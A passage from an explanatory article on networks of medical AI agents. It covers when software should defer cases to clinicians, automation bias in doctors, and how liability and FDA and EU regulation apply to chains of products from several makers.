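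The paper illustrates this with two agents that are each "80% interpretable" but less so together. Nobody can measure such a percentage, and Salehi and colleagues describe their analysis as mainly conceptual. But a network can also be easier to inspect than one large model doing the whole job, because staff can read and change the messages between its agents.

In their earlier paper, Hillis and colleagues pointed out that doctors already accept treatments they don't fully understand. Regulators approved paracetamol and lithium despite incomplete knowledge of how they work. On this view, software whose reasoning is obscure can be acceptable if researchers test its effect on patients, and not only its accuracy on stored data. Doctors could then rely on the software as far as its results justify, rather than accepting it blindly or rejecting it.

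The comparison works best for a product that stays the same. IDx-DR comes fairly close because its developers froze the whole chain before testing it, but the trial measured accuracy, not whether patients kept their sight. Doctors can also investigate harm without knowing the mechanism. If a patient develops a rash, a doctor can stop a suspected drug and see whether the rash clears. Investigators can test a network in a similar way by replaying a case with one message changed to see whether the decision changes.

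It works less well for a network that keeps changing. A paracetamol tablet contains the same molecule as the tablets in earlier trials, but a network can become a different product every few weeks as its components get updates. Its inputs can change too. Hillis and colleagues note that an algorithm can become less accurate when a hospital switches to stronger MRI machines, even if nobody has altered the algorithm. A network of separately tested products is also more like a combination of drugs, whose safety doesn't follow from trials of each drug alone.

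Follow-up after approval is also weaker for radiology software than for drugs. Later trials and monitoring have led regulators to withdraw some drugs. For radiology software, Hillis and colleagues found that follow-up concentrated on malfunctions and serious injuries, with little systematic checking of whether the software remained accurate. They think follow-up could eventually be better for software than for drugs, since some algorithms can get feedback on their accuracy almost immediately. But drug regulation is an imperfect model, because many drugs that reached patients early on preliminary evidence never had their benefits confirmed.

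An explanation is most valuable when a hospital wants to predict the effect of an untested change. Outcome data from Bern could show how well BEACON worked under the unit's existing habits, but only an analysis of the model revealed how much it depended on recent lactate tests. Knowing this, the hospital could test BEACON together with any new program to reduce blood tests before any patient was at risk.

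## When should the network hand a case to a person?

A hospital can let a network act alone on some cases and pass the rest to a person, an approach called deferral. The software estimates how reliable its answer is for each patient and acts alone only if the estimate is above a threshold. The same network can therefore work at A3 on Liu and Liu's scale for one patient and at A1 for the next. Tiered Agentic Oversight follows a similar rule but sends difficult cases to further agents.

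A higher confidence threshold leaves fewer mistakes among the cases the software handles alone, but it sends more cases to people. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the confidence estimate separates right answers from wrong ones and how well people handle the cases they receive.

### Three signals of reliability

In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of making this estimate. They used the records of 551 patients from a Boston hospital, each with one of seven conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. The agent questioned an LLM playing the patient, looked up test results and gave a diagnosis. It ran on local computers, so no records went to an outside company. The study was a simulation on past records and affected nobody's care.

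The network can use the model's own probabilities to decide when to hand over a case. An LLM assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, and Zhang and colleagues scored each diagnosis by taking the geometric mean of these probabilities. If a diagnosis consisted of two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its score would be √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The score measures how predictable the wording was, so a diagnosis that uses a familiar phrase can score highly even if it is wrong.

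Another signal is stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues measured it by counting the words that express doubt, rather than asking the agent how sure it was. An explanation of 100 words with three such words would score about 0.97.

The last signal is consistency. The researchers ran each case five times from the beginning. Another model then compared the meanings of the five diagnoses, so that "appendicitis" and "acute appendicitis" would count as nearly the same. A score of 1 means all five agreed.

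Consistency of the diagnosis was the best measure for telling correct diagnoses from incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for the probabilities. This means a randomly chosen correct diagnosis would have a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 86% of the time. Words of doubt were more informative in the agent's written reasoning (AUC 0.792) than in its short diagnosis.

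### What a threshold does to 1,000 patients

At a consistency threshold of 0.90, the agent kept 49.4% of cases and was right on 98.9% of them. At those rates, out of 1,000 patients, the agent would keep 494 cases, get about 5 of them wrong, and hand the other 506 to a person.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent handles the case alone | 489 | 5 | 494 |
| Agent defers to a person | 417 | 89 | 506 |

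Deferral sent 89 of the agent's 94 mistakes to a person, but also 417 cases the agent had right. A threshold on the probabilities did worse. At its strictest reported setting, the agent kept only 22.5% of cases and was right on 97.6% of them. It would therefore handle fewer than half as many patients alone as it would with deferral, and make about as many mistakes.

The estimate of five mistakes is uncertain because it is based on only three errors in 272 cases. The true error rate could be almost 3%, which would mean 14 mistakes among the 494. But some apparent errors were faults in the records. In one case, the agent agreed with the radiology report, but the hospital's coding system had no code for the disease, so the record contained a different code.

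The threshold also does not transfer from one system to another. With three runs per case instead of five, a threshold of 0.90 let through seven errors, and with ten runs it let through one. Swapping the model that compares the diagnoses raised the share of cases kept at a threshold of 0.85 from 62.6% to 73.9%. Extra runs also cost money, since five runs use about five times as much computation as one.

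Harder cases weaken the method further. On 990 cases based on published case reports, the AUC of consistency fell to 0.719. At the best threshold tested, the agent kept 32.0% of cases and was right on 89.9% of those. Out of 1,000 such patients, it would handle 320 alone and get about 32 wrong. An agent design that looks safe in a test on common emergencies could therefore be unsafe in a clinic that sees unusual diseases. The agent was also less accurate for older patients. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which deferral harmed patients with under-represented conditions even though the model's confidence looked well calibrated overall.

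### Two agents in a row

Every agent in a network that can defer to a person adds a point where a case may stop. If two agents like this one, each keeping 49.4% of the cases it received, acted in sequence and deferred independently, only 24% of cases would pass both without going to a person. With five such agents, only about 29 in 1,000 would. For half of all cases to pass five agents without going to a person, each agent would have to keep 87% of the cases it received.

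Real agents probably wouldn't defer independently, because an unusual patient may be difficult for both agents. If two agents deferred on exactly the same patients, 49% of cases would pass. That would save staff time, but the second agent's threshold would catch nothing the first had let through.

### Why a consistent agent can be wrong

Consistency measures how much an agent's answer varies when its input stays the same, so it cannot detect an error in the input. If Athni's detector labels a complex fracture "simple", the triage agent may assign a low priority in all five runs. Its consistency score would then be 1, and the network would not hand the case to a person.

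In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues withheld the medical history from the LLM that played the patient, which then had to make up symptoms. The agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%, and its consistency also fell sharply. The scores based on probabilities and expressions of doubt changed much less, and for pneumonia both rose as accuracy fell. The drop in consistency may not apply to a wrong label stored in the record, because that label is identical in every run. The simulated patient could invent a different story each time, which would make the diagnoses vary.

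Rerunning the whole network from the original X-ray may not help either, because many narrow algorithms always return the same answer for the same image. Even with correct input, an agent can make the same mistake repeatedly. In one of the published cases, the agent settled on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, for a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland.

Running difficult cases more often doesn't solve this problem. Karnam and Joshi (2026), in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built a chain of three agents that label a text "safe", "unsafe" or "escalate". Each agent keeps sampling answers until one label is clearly ahead. If it uses up its allowance first, it passes the text to the next agent, and a text that none of the three can settle goes to a clinician. The number of samples needed is about

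n = 2 ln(2/δ) / Δ²

where Δ is the gap between the probabilities of the most common label and the runner-up, and δ is the accepted chance of picking the wrong leader. With δ at 5%, a gap of 0.5 requires about 30 samples and a gap of 0.25 requires about 118. The software samples separately for each of the three labels, so even the easier text takes about 90 calls to the model.

Karnam and Joshi tested this on 161 chatbot responses and 250 Reddit posts, not on patients. On the chatbot responses, the rate of false alarms fell from 15.9% with a single agent to 9.5% with the chain. The published rates imply seven false alarms among 44 safe responses compared with four among 42, so chance could explain the difference. The same chain with one call per agent raised five false alarms. An allowance of 50 calls per agent was too small for any label to get far enough ahead, so every text went to a person.

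The extra sampling did not reduce the number of missed cases. Among 50 posts from a forum about suicide, every working version of the system missed the same five. Some of these may be labelling problems, since two posts denied any suicidal intent and a carer wrote a third. But the method's mathematical guarantee applies only to the label the model would give most often, and that label can be wrong.

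Some unstable cases need another test more than a doctor's opinion. One of Zhang and colleagues' patients had a urinary infection but no urine test on record, and the agent's diagnosis varied between runs. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) therefore treats asking for missing information and handing the case to a clinician as separate choices. In a network, an agent could send a case back upstream to request another X-ray view.

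### What do clinicians do with a deferred case?

Simulations of deferral usually assume that clinicians handle deferred cases as well as they would have without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians chose treatments in written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each.

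The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to two groups. Everyone first treated three patients without AI. One group then saw every AI prediction, while the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to be wrong. The table covers only the conditions on which the AI's prediction was likely to be wrong.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
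|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI shows its prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral prevented the increase in unneeded treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. The difference in overall accuracy between deferral and no AI could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. When the AI gave no answer, clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

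This resembles a program treating "not assessed" as "no fracture". A hospital could hide the AI's other predictions until the clinician has made an independent assessment, but those predictions would then save less time.

### Do doctors notice wrong advice?

If the hospital instead asks a doctor to approve the software's answer, it has to consider automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

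Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training each diagnosed six written cases. All could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Since the errors affected only half of the cases, the loss on those cases may have been about twice as large.

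Warnings about particular answers seem to help. The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light based on three other LLMs' ratings of each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two warnings, and the traffic light would stay green if the other models shared ChatGPT's mistake. Explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

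All of these experiments used simulated cases, often with far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in routine care, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who received a chatbot's material and those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the material wholesale, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a serious error. Rare errors may also be harder to catch than frequent ones. A doctor who checked the 494 cases that Zhang and colleagues' agent kept would encounter about one mistake in every 90.

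### Approving every case or checking a sample

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested requiring a doctor's approval for every case, using 60 simulated consultations with actors as patients. Google's g-AMIE took the history and drafted a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. A primary care doctor then edited the drafts and decided whether to send the message. This review took the doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

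The doctors accepted the message, sometimes after editing it, in 56 of the 60 cases. Their edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in only four cases and made it worse in 13. Vedadi and colleagues caution that these results probably underestimate what clinicians can do, because the set-up was unfamiliar. Still, a doctor's signature on every case does not prove that the doctor has corrected the errors, even if the doctor is liable for the result.

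A hospital can instead review a sample of cases after the software has acted, much as some doctors already audit nurse practitioners' charts. The table compares the arrangements for 1,000 patients. It combines Vedadi and colleagues' time saving with Zhang and colleagues' error rates, and assumes that a consultation takes ten minutes, which is an invented figure.

| Arrangement | Doctors' time | What it can catch |
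|---|---|---|
| A doctor sees every patient | 167 hours | Depends on the doctor alone |
| A doctor approves every case | 100 hours | Any of the 94 errors, if the doctor notices it |
| A doctor takes the deferred cases | 84 hours | Up to 89 of the 94 errors |
| The same, plus a review of 25 of the other 494 cases | 87 hours | Up to 89 errors, and signs that the software is getting worse |

Deferral probably saves less time than this, because the deferred cases are likely to be the slow ones. A sample also does little for individual patients, because a random 25 of the 494 cases would include at least one of the five mistakes only about 23% of the time, and by then the software would already have acted. But if the error rate among those cases rose to 10%, the sample would include at least one error 93% of the time.

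Someone also needs time to do the checking. Miura, Takahashi and Kubota (2026), in *Generative AI Needs a Pilot*, call this work a "verification tax" and warn that it will fall on doctors by default. They propose that advanced practice nurses get protected time to check drafts and messages first, and that medication changes and orders always go to an authorised prescriber, however consistent the software's answers are. They argue for this without measurements of time saved or errors caught.

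### Separate jobs for AI and radiologists

Rajpurkar and Topol (2025) argue that radiologists do badly with AI advice because they don't know when to trust it, and would do better if their jobs were clearly separate from the AI's. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* summarises the three ways to divide the work described in their editorial.

| Arrangement | Who does what | Likely saving | Likely weakness |
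|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | AI prepares the background from the patient's record, then the radiologist interprets the scan | Time spent searching the record | The radiologist may not notice an omission |
| Doctor first | The radiologist interprets the scan, then AI drafts the report and follow-up | Time spent writing | AI can't point out a missed finding before the radiologist decides |
| Case allocation | AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and both work on the rest | Whole readings | Nobody may see a case that the software misallocates |

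The savings and weaknesses in the table are inferences, since Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to measure them. A hospital could switch between arrangements. In one of their examples, a trauma centre uses the AI-first arrangement for overnight chest X-rays and the doctor-first arrangement when teaching trainees.

Case allocation has the best evidence from real patients, which comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial. Standard practice is for two radiologists to read every examination. In the trial, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, mammograms that the AI scored as low or intermediate risk went to one radiologist and high-risk ones went to two, and the AI also supported the radiologists' decisions. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to one radiologist.

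*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives results from the MASAI trial for 105,915 women. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other group, and radiologists did 44.2% less screen reading with AI support. False positives did not rise significantly. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later results, including 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, which was not a statistically significant difference. MASAI is good evidence for using AI to decide where a second reader is needed, but it didn't test whether AI can clear cases alone, because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

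### When a person makes the result worse

Handing a case to a person helps only if people do better than the software on such cases. Emanuel and colleagues argue in a JAMA essay that people often won't. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that the essay cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding a person improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. Two of the essay's four authors have business interests in medical AI, and most of the evidence for AI's superiority comes from simulations.

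Their argument still applies to the 506 deferred cases. The agent was right on 417 of these (82%), so deferral would reduce errors only if doctors were right more often. If doctors were right on 75%, deferral would increase the number of wrong diagnoses from 89 to about 127. These cases are probably difficult, so 75% is plausible.

A hospital can test whether doctors do better than the agent on deferred cases by having them diagnose those cases during a silent trial, without seeing the agent's answers. If the doctors do worse, their review may not make these patients safer, and the hospital could order further tests or have a specialist take the cases.

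## Who is responsible for a decision that several algorithms made?

Suppose a hospital uses three products from three makers on wrist X-rays. An image check passes a slightly blurred X-ray, as its specification allows. A fracture detector with a stated sensitivity of 95% labels it "no fracture". A worklist program, designed to remove normal examinations from the radiologists' reading list, then closes the case. The emergency doctor sees "no fracture" and sends the patient home, expecting a radiologist's report the next day. No radiologist reads the X-ray, and the fracture heals badly.

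All three products worked within their specifications. But the detector's instructions were written on the assumption that a radiologist would read every X-ray, and the worklist program's instructions on the assumption that a radiologist had decided the X-ray was normal. The firm that connected the two products removed the radiologist without changing either product.

### What each party could have known

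| Party | What it knew or could have found out | What it probably could not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the image check | Some of the images it passes are poor | Nobody would look at those images again |
| Maker of the detector | It misses one fracture in 20 | Its "no fracture" would cancel the radiologist's reading |
| Maker of the worklist program | It closes whatever arrives marked as normal | The mark came from software |
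| Firm that connected the products | The two sets of instructions conflict | How often the combination would fail, unless it ran a test |
| Hospital | Radiologists were reading fewer wrist X-rays | Why the detector missed this fracture |
| Emergency doctor | How the wrist looked and felt | No radiologist would read the X-ray |

If responsibility depends on what someone could have foreseen and prevented, the connecting firm and the hospital bear the most. The makers also bear some, because a company that advertises an interface to other software can expect customers to use it, and could easily add a field to each message stating that a radiologist has not confirmed the result. The doctor bears the least, unless the wrist was so swollen or tender that the doctor should not have relied on a negative X-ray alone.

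Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is persuasive for a single product, since a hospital usually can't examine the model inside it, but less so for a combination of products, because the detector's maker may never have seen the worklist program.

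The same dispute came up in an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices. MedTech Dive reports that medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, while device companies opposed new requirements. The American Hospital Association has also asked the FDA to limit how much evaluation users must do. If manufacturers test only their own products and hospitals do little testing, nobody tests how the products work together.

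### Proving who caused the harm

In the United States, an injured patient usually has to show that someone was negligent or that a product was defective. A detector with 95% sensitivity will miss some fractures without being defective. A court could still find fault with its design, or with instructions that failed to warn against a foreseeable misuse.

FDA clearance doesn't necessarily protect a maker from lawsuits either. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker cleared through the 510(k) route, which is for devices similar to one already on sale. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked most such claims against devices that had passed the FDA's stricter premarket approval. Most AI devices use the 510(k) route.

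The patient must also show that the fault caused the injury, usually to the standard of "more likely than not". Suppose the detector misses fractures in 50 of 1,000 patients with fractures, and radiologists reading those X-rays the next day would have found 40 of the 50. Removing the radiologists then caused 80% of the missed fractures to go untreated, even though the detector made all the original errors. Each of the 50 patients could argue that a radiologist would probably have found their fracture.

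But the Finnish comparison of two detectors found that the fractures software misses are often subtle. If radiologists would have found only 20 of the 50, each patient would have had a 40% chance of having the fracture found, and each might lose in court even though the hospital's change would have harmed 20 people. A trace could show which program closed a patient's case, but not whether a radiologist would have noticed that patient's fracture.

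US states differ on whether a patient can collect full damages from any one of several parties at fault. This matters if the connecting firm is most at fault but has little money.

### Clearing products one at a time

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a device cleared through 510(k) must be "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technology and test results. In the wrist case, the FDA would compare the detector with an earlier detector and, if the worklist program counts as a device, the worklist program with an earlier one. Neither review would test what happens when one product acts on the other's output.

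The connecting software might not need a review. US law excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it only transfers, stores or displays device data and is not intended to interpret them. A firm that sold the three products together as a way to clear wrist X-rays without a radiologist would be making a medical claim and would probably need authorisation, but a firm that sold only "integration" might not. Firms therefore have a reason to describe their work modestly.

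Nonbinding FDA guidance from 2017 recommends that makers of connectable devices state the purpose of each interface and test it. Makers can do this only for connections they expect.

Requiring a new clearance for every combination would close the gap but would be very burdensome. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the AHA estimates that more than 96% of AI devices go through 510(k) and complains that the process already limits how many uses a company can seek approval for at once. With several versions of each component in use, the FDA could not review every combination anyway.

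### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that touches on these problems, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the FDA's web page on the paper, it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose policy changes. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it discusses. It covers only devices that use generative AI, such as LLMs, so it would not apply to the wrist network if all three products were narrow algorithms.

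Guidance may be years away. The law firm Covington's analysis, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance documents came years later.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging the risk of each software function by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. It lists four levels of independence. The table matches them roughly with Liu and Liu's autonomy levels and with invented examples for a wrist X-ray.

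| FDA's level | Liu and Liu's level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-directive information | A0 or A1 | Software displays an 8% probability of a fracture |
| Action-directing information | A1 | Software advises the doctor to send the patient home |
| Action under a clinician's supervision | A2 | Software prepares to close the case, and a radiologist confirms |
| Fully autonomous action | A3 or A4 | Software closes the case without approval |

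Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples of risk. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on adjusting insulin is high-risk even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not make it less directive.

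The FDA's levels, unlike Liu and Liu's, apply to a function of a device, regardless of the workflow it is used in. They would therefore reflect the detector's connection to the worklist program only if someone reassessed the detector in its new setting.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) proposes a way to do this. The Chamber supports the two axes but wants the severity axis to reflect the actual path from output to clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. That would be the right test for the wrist network, but the detector's maker couldn't apply it alone because the hospital decides whether a radiologist reads the X-ray.

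The Chamber also wants objective criteria for placing a device on each axis. It warns that sharp boundaries could lead companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. Covington adds that the paper does not explain how its grid relates to the three existing risk classes for medical devices.

### Testing a device like a trainee doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to the evidence it requires before a device is sold, modelled on how doctors qualify. Digital Health Insights quotes the agency's reasoning that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" to a generative device, just as nobody examines a medical student on every possible patient. A company would test its device on standard tasks and then confirm the results in realistic conditions, which could involve old patient data, a silent trial or a prospective study.

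Innolitics lists ten elements of the proposed tests. One covers agents, including whether an agent plans within safe limits, recognises its tools' errors, and stops for a person before an irreversible action. Other elements cover calling for help, admitting uncertainty, and resisting prompt injection. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the subject because it helps companies through FDA review, but its account quotes the paper in detail.

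The tests would apply to the finished device as the company intends people to use it, not to the underlying model alone. This would help when one company sells a network as a single product, because it would have to test the hand-offs too. In the wrist case, the hospital has three finished devices from three companies, and no company is responsible for submitting the combination.

The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it suggests general ability. It would rather the FDA ask for evidence on specific tasks, including evidence of where a system performs unreliably. Lenz finds the proposed methods reasonable but essentially the same as verification and validation under new names. Lenz also argues that the pass mark for any test has to come from the device's requirements, and that the paper skips the question of how a company should write those requirements when the device's output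 varies.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. A company might repeat the original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of outputs, or watch for gradual changes in performance.

Innolitics strongly favours this exchange. It argues that a study before sale measures one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. But patients would bear the added uncertainty in the meantime. Lenz, who advises on device regulation, doubts that much will change, because FDA guidance has allowed a similar exchange for other devices but the agency has been reluctant to use it.

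In December 2025, the FDA announced a pilot called TEMPO that takes a similar approach. It lets selected makers offer digital devices for certain chronic conditions before the FDA has authorised them, while the makers collect data on patient outcomes. TEMPO could show whether companies collect useful data once their products are in use. But because it selects individual makers and products, it is unlikely to show who should monitor a chain of products from several companies.

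In its discussion paper, the FDA asks for advice on how to divide monitoring among makers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and standards bodies, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In the wrist case, the detector's maker could repeat its tests every month and find the same 95% sensitivity. The hospital, not the maker, would see patients return with fractures that nobody had read. It would need to report those cases to all three makers and the connecting firm, because none of them could recognise the pattern from its own data.

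### Shared models and chains of actions

Products from different makers may rely on the same general-purpose model, or foundation model. The FDA suggests that the developer could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file on the model's training data, known failures and planned updates. A device maker could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), another law firm's account, explains that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device maker would remain responsible for its own product.

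Such files could help the FDA notice that an agent and the program meant to check it use the same model and may therefore make the same mistakes. The main weakness is that filing would be voluntary. Innolitics notes that the FDA asks what would make the scheme useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. A developer could also update the model without telling the device makers, an issue the FDA raises separately.

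The FDA asks how agents' autonomy, tool use, human oversight and chains of related actions should affect the standard a device must meet. It does not propose separate rules for agents. According to Hall Render, agents that coordinate care, write notes or support workflow may fall outside the FDA's authority, but an agent that controls another medical device or takes a clinically significant action could fall within it.

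Programs in the same network could fall on different sides of this boundary. In Athni's emergency department, the fracture detector is clearly a medical device, but the program that allocates rooms might count as workflow support. If the room program gives a patient with a complex fracture a low priority, the error affects the patient's care, yet the FDA might never have reviewed the program.

The FDA has little experience with such products. The Congressional Research Service found no generative AI device that the FDA appeared to have authorised, and MedTech Dive likewise reports none on the market. Innolitics disagrees, citing UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics says that an LLM conducts UpDoc's conversations but the clinical decisions follow a fixed protocol. The disagreement may therefore be partly about whether a product like this counts as generative AI.

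The comment period closed on 19 October with no consensus. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for oversight in proportion to risk, which few would oppose. Even if the FDA adopted everything in its paper, that would not settle the harder question of who tests a combination that no company sells.

### Closer to a rule for combinations in Europe

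The EU's Medical Device Regulation deals with combinations more directly. It defines a "system" as a combination of products intended to be connected or used together for a medical purpose. A firm that sells such a system must declare that it has checked the products' compatibility according to the manufacturers' instructions. If the combination does not fit the products' original purposes, it counts as a device in its own right.

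The wrist network would need its own assessment under this rule because it removes the radiologist whom the detector's instructions require. But the rule applies to firms that put a system on the market. A hospital that connects the products for its own patients may instead come under lighter rules for devices that hospitals make and use themselves. A gap therefore remains, though it is narrower than in the United States.

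The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because the device rules already require an outside body to assess it. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses.

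The later date therefore applies to the fracture detector, but the separate list includes systems for triaging emergency patients. In a network like Athni's, the triage agent might have to comply eight months before the detector that supplies its input. Under the Act, a hospital or connecting firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also take on its maker's duties. Whether connecting two products counts as such a modification will probably depend on whether it changes the purpose the maker had approved.

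An injured patient can separately seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same injury, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. A court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the patient shows that this is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

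Under these rules, the patient would not have to work out each company's share of the blame. The strongest objection is that a maker responsible for a small defect could have to pay for the whole injury and then try to recover the money from the other makers. Makers might respond by forbidding connections to other companies' products, including useful ones.

### Deciding responsibility in advance

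Clinical groups have told the US health department that unclear liability is holding back the use of AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption*. Two recent proposals try to settle more of the liability question before anyone is hurt.

The American Medical Association published a framework for agentic AI in October 2026. Bruce reports that it requires agents to earn clinical authority through evidence and includes four questions to guide decisions on liability and licensure. Junior doctors earn authority in a similar way, getting more freedom after they perform well under supervision.

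The comparison has limits, because an update can change an agent and evidence about one agent does not transfer to a network. Even if the detector in the wrist case had earned the authority to advise radiologists, the hospital could learn little from that record about whether the detector's answers should close cases.

Liu and Liu's automation scope of practice avoids part of this problem because it permits a particular action in a particular workflow. For the wrist network, the hospital would have had to write down that software may remove an X-ray from the reading list, and under what conditions. Someone comparing that entry with the detector's instructions would probably have noticed the missing radiologist. Liu and Liu also propose controls for interacting systems, and want the hospital to withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when its supporting conditions no longer hold.

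| Party | What the document could commit it to |
|---|---|
| Each maker | State which uses of its output it has tested, and announce updates before they take effect |
| Connecting firm | Compare the instructions of all the products and test the combination |
| Hospital | Name the person who approves each permission, and track what happens to patients |
| Clinician | Review the cases the network sends, with the original X-ray and enough time |

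The division of responsibility in the table is an illustration, not part of Liu and Liu's proposal. It gives each party duties it has the information to carry out. A doctor would not be responsible for a reading that the network cancelled without notice.

The strongest objection to written permission is that it may shift blame without reducing harm. After an injury, an algorithm's maker could use the hospital's signature to blame the hospital, even if the hospital had relied on the maker's incomplete figures. That would give the hospital a reason to keep the document vague or to make a clinician sign for every case.

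A small hospital may lack the staff to compare the algorithms' instructions and test the algorithms together. It could require the firm that connects them to do both and to carry insurance for errors the combined system makes. An insurer that expected to pay for missed fractures would have its own reason to check whether a radiologist still reads the X-rays.
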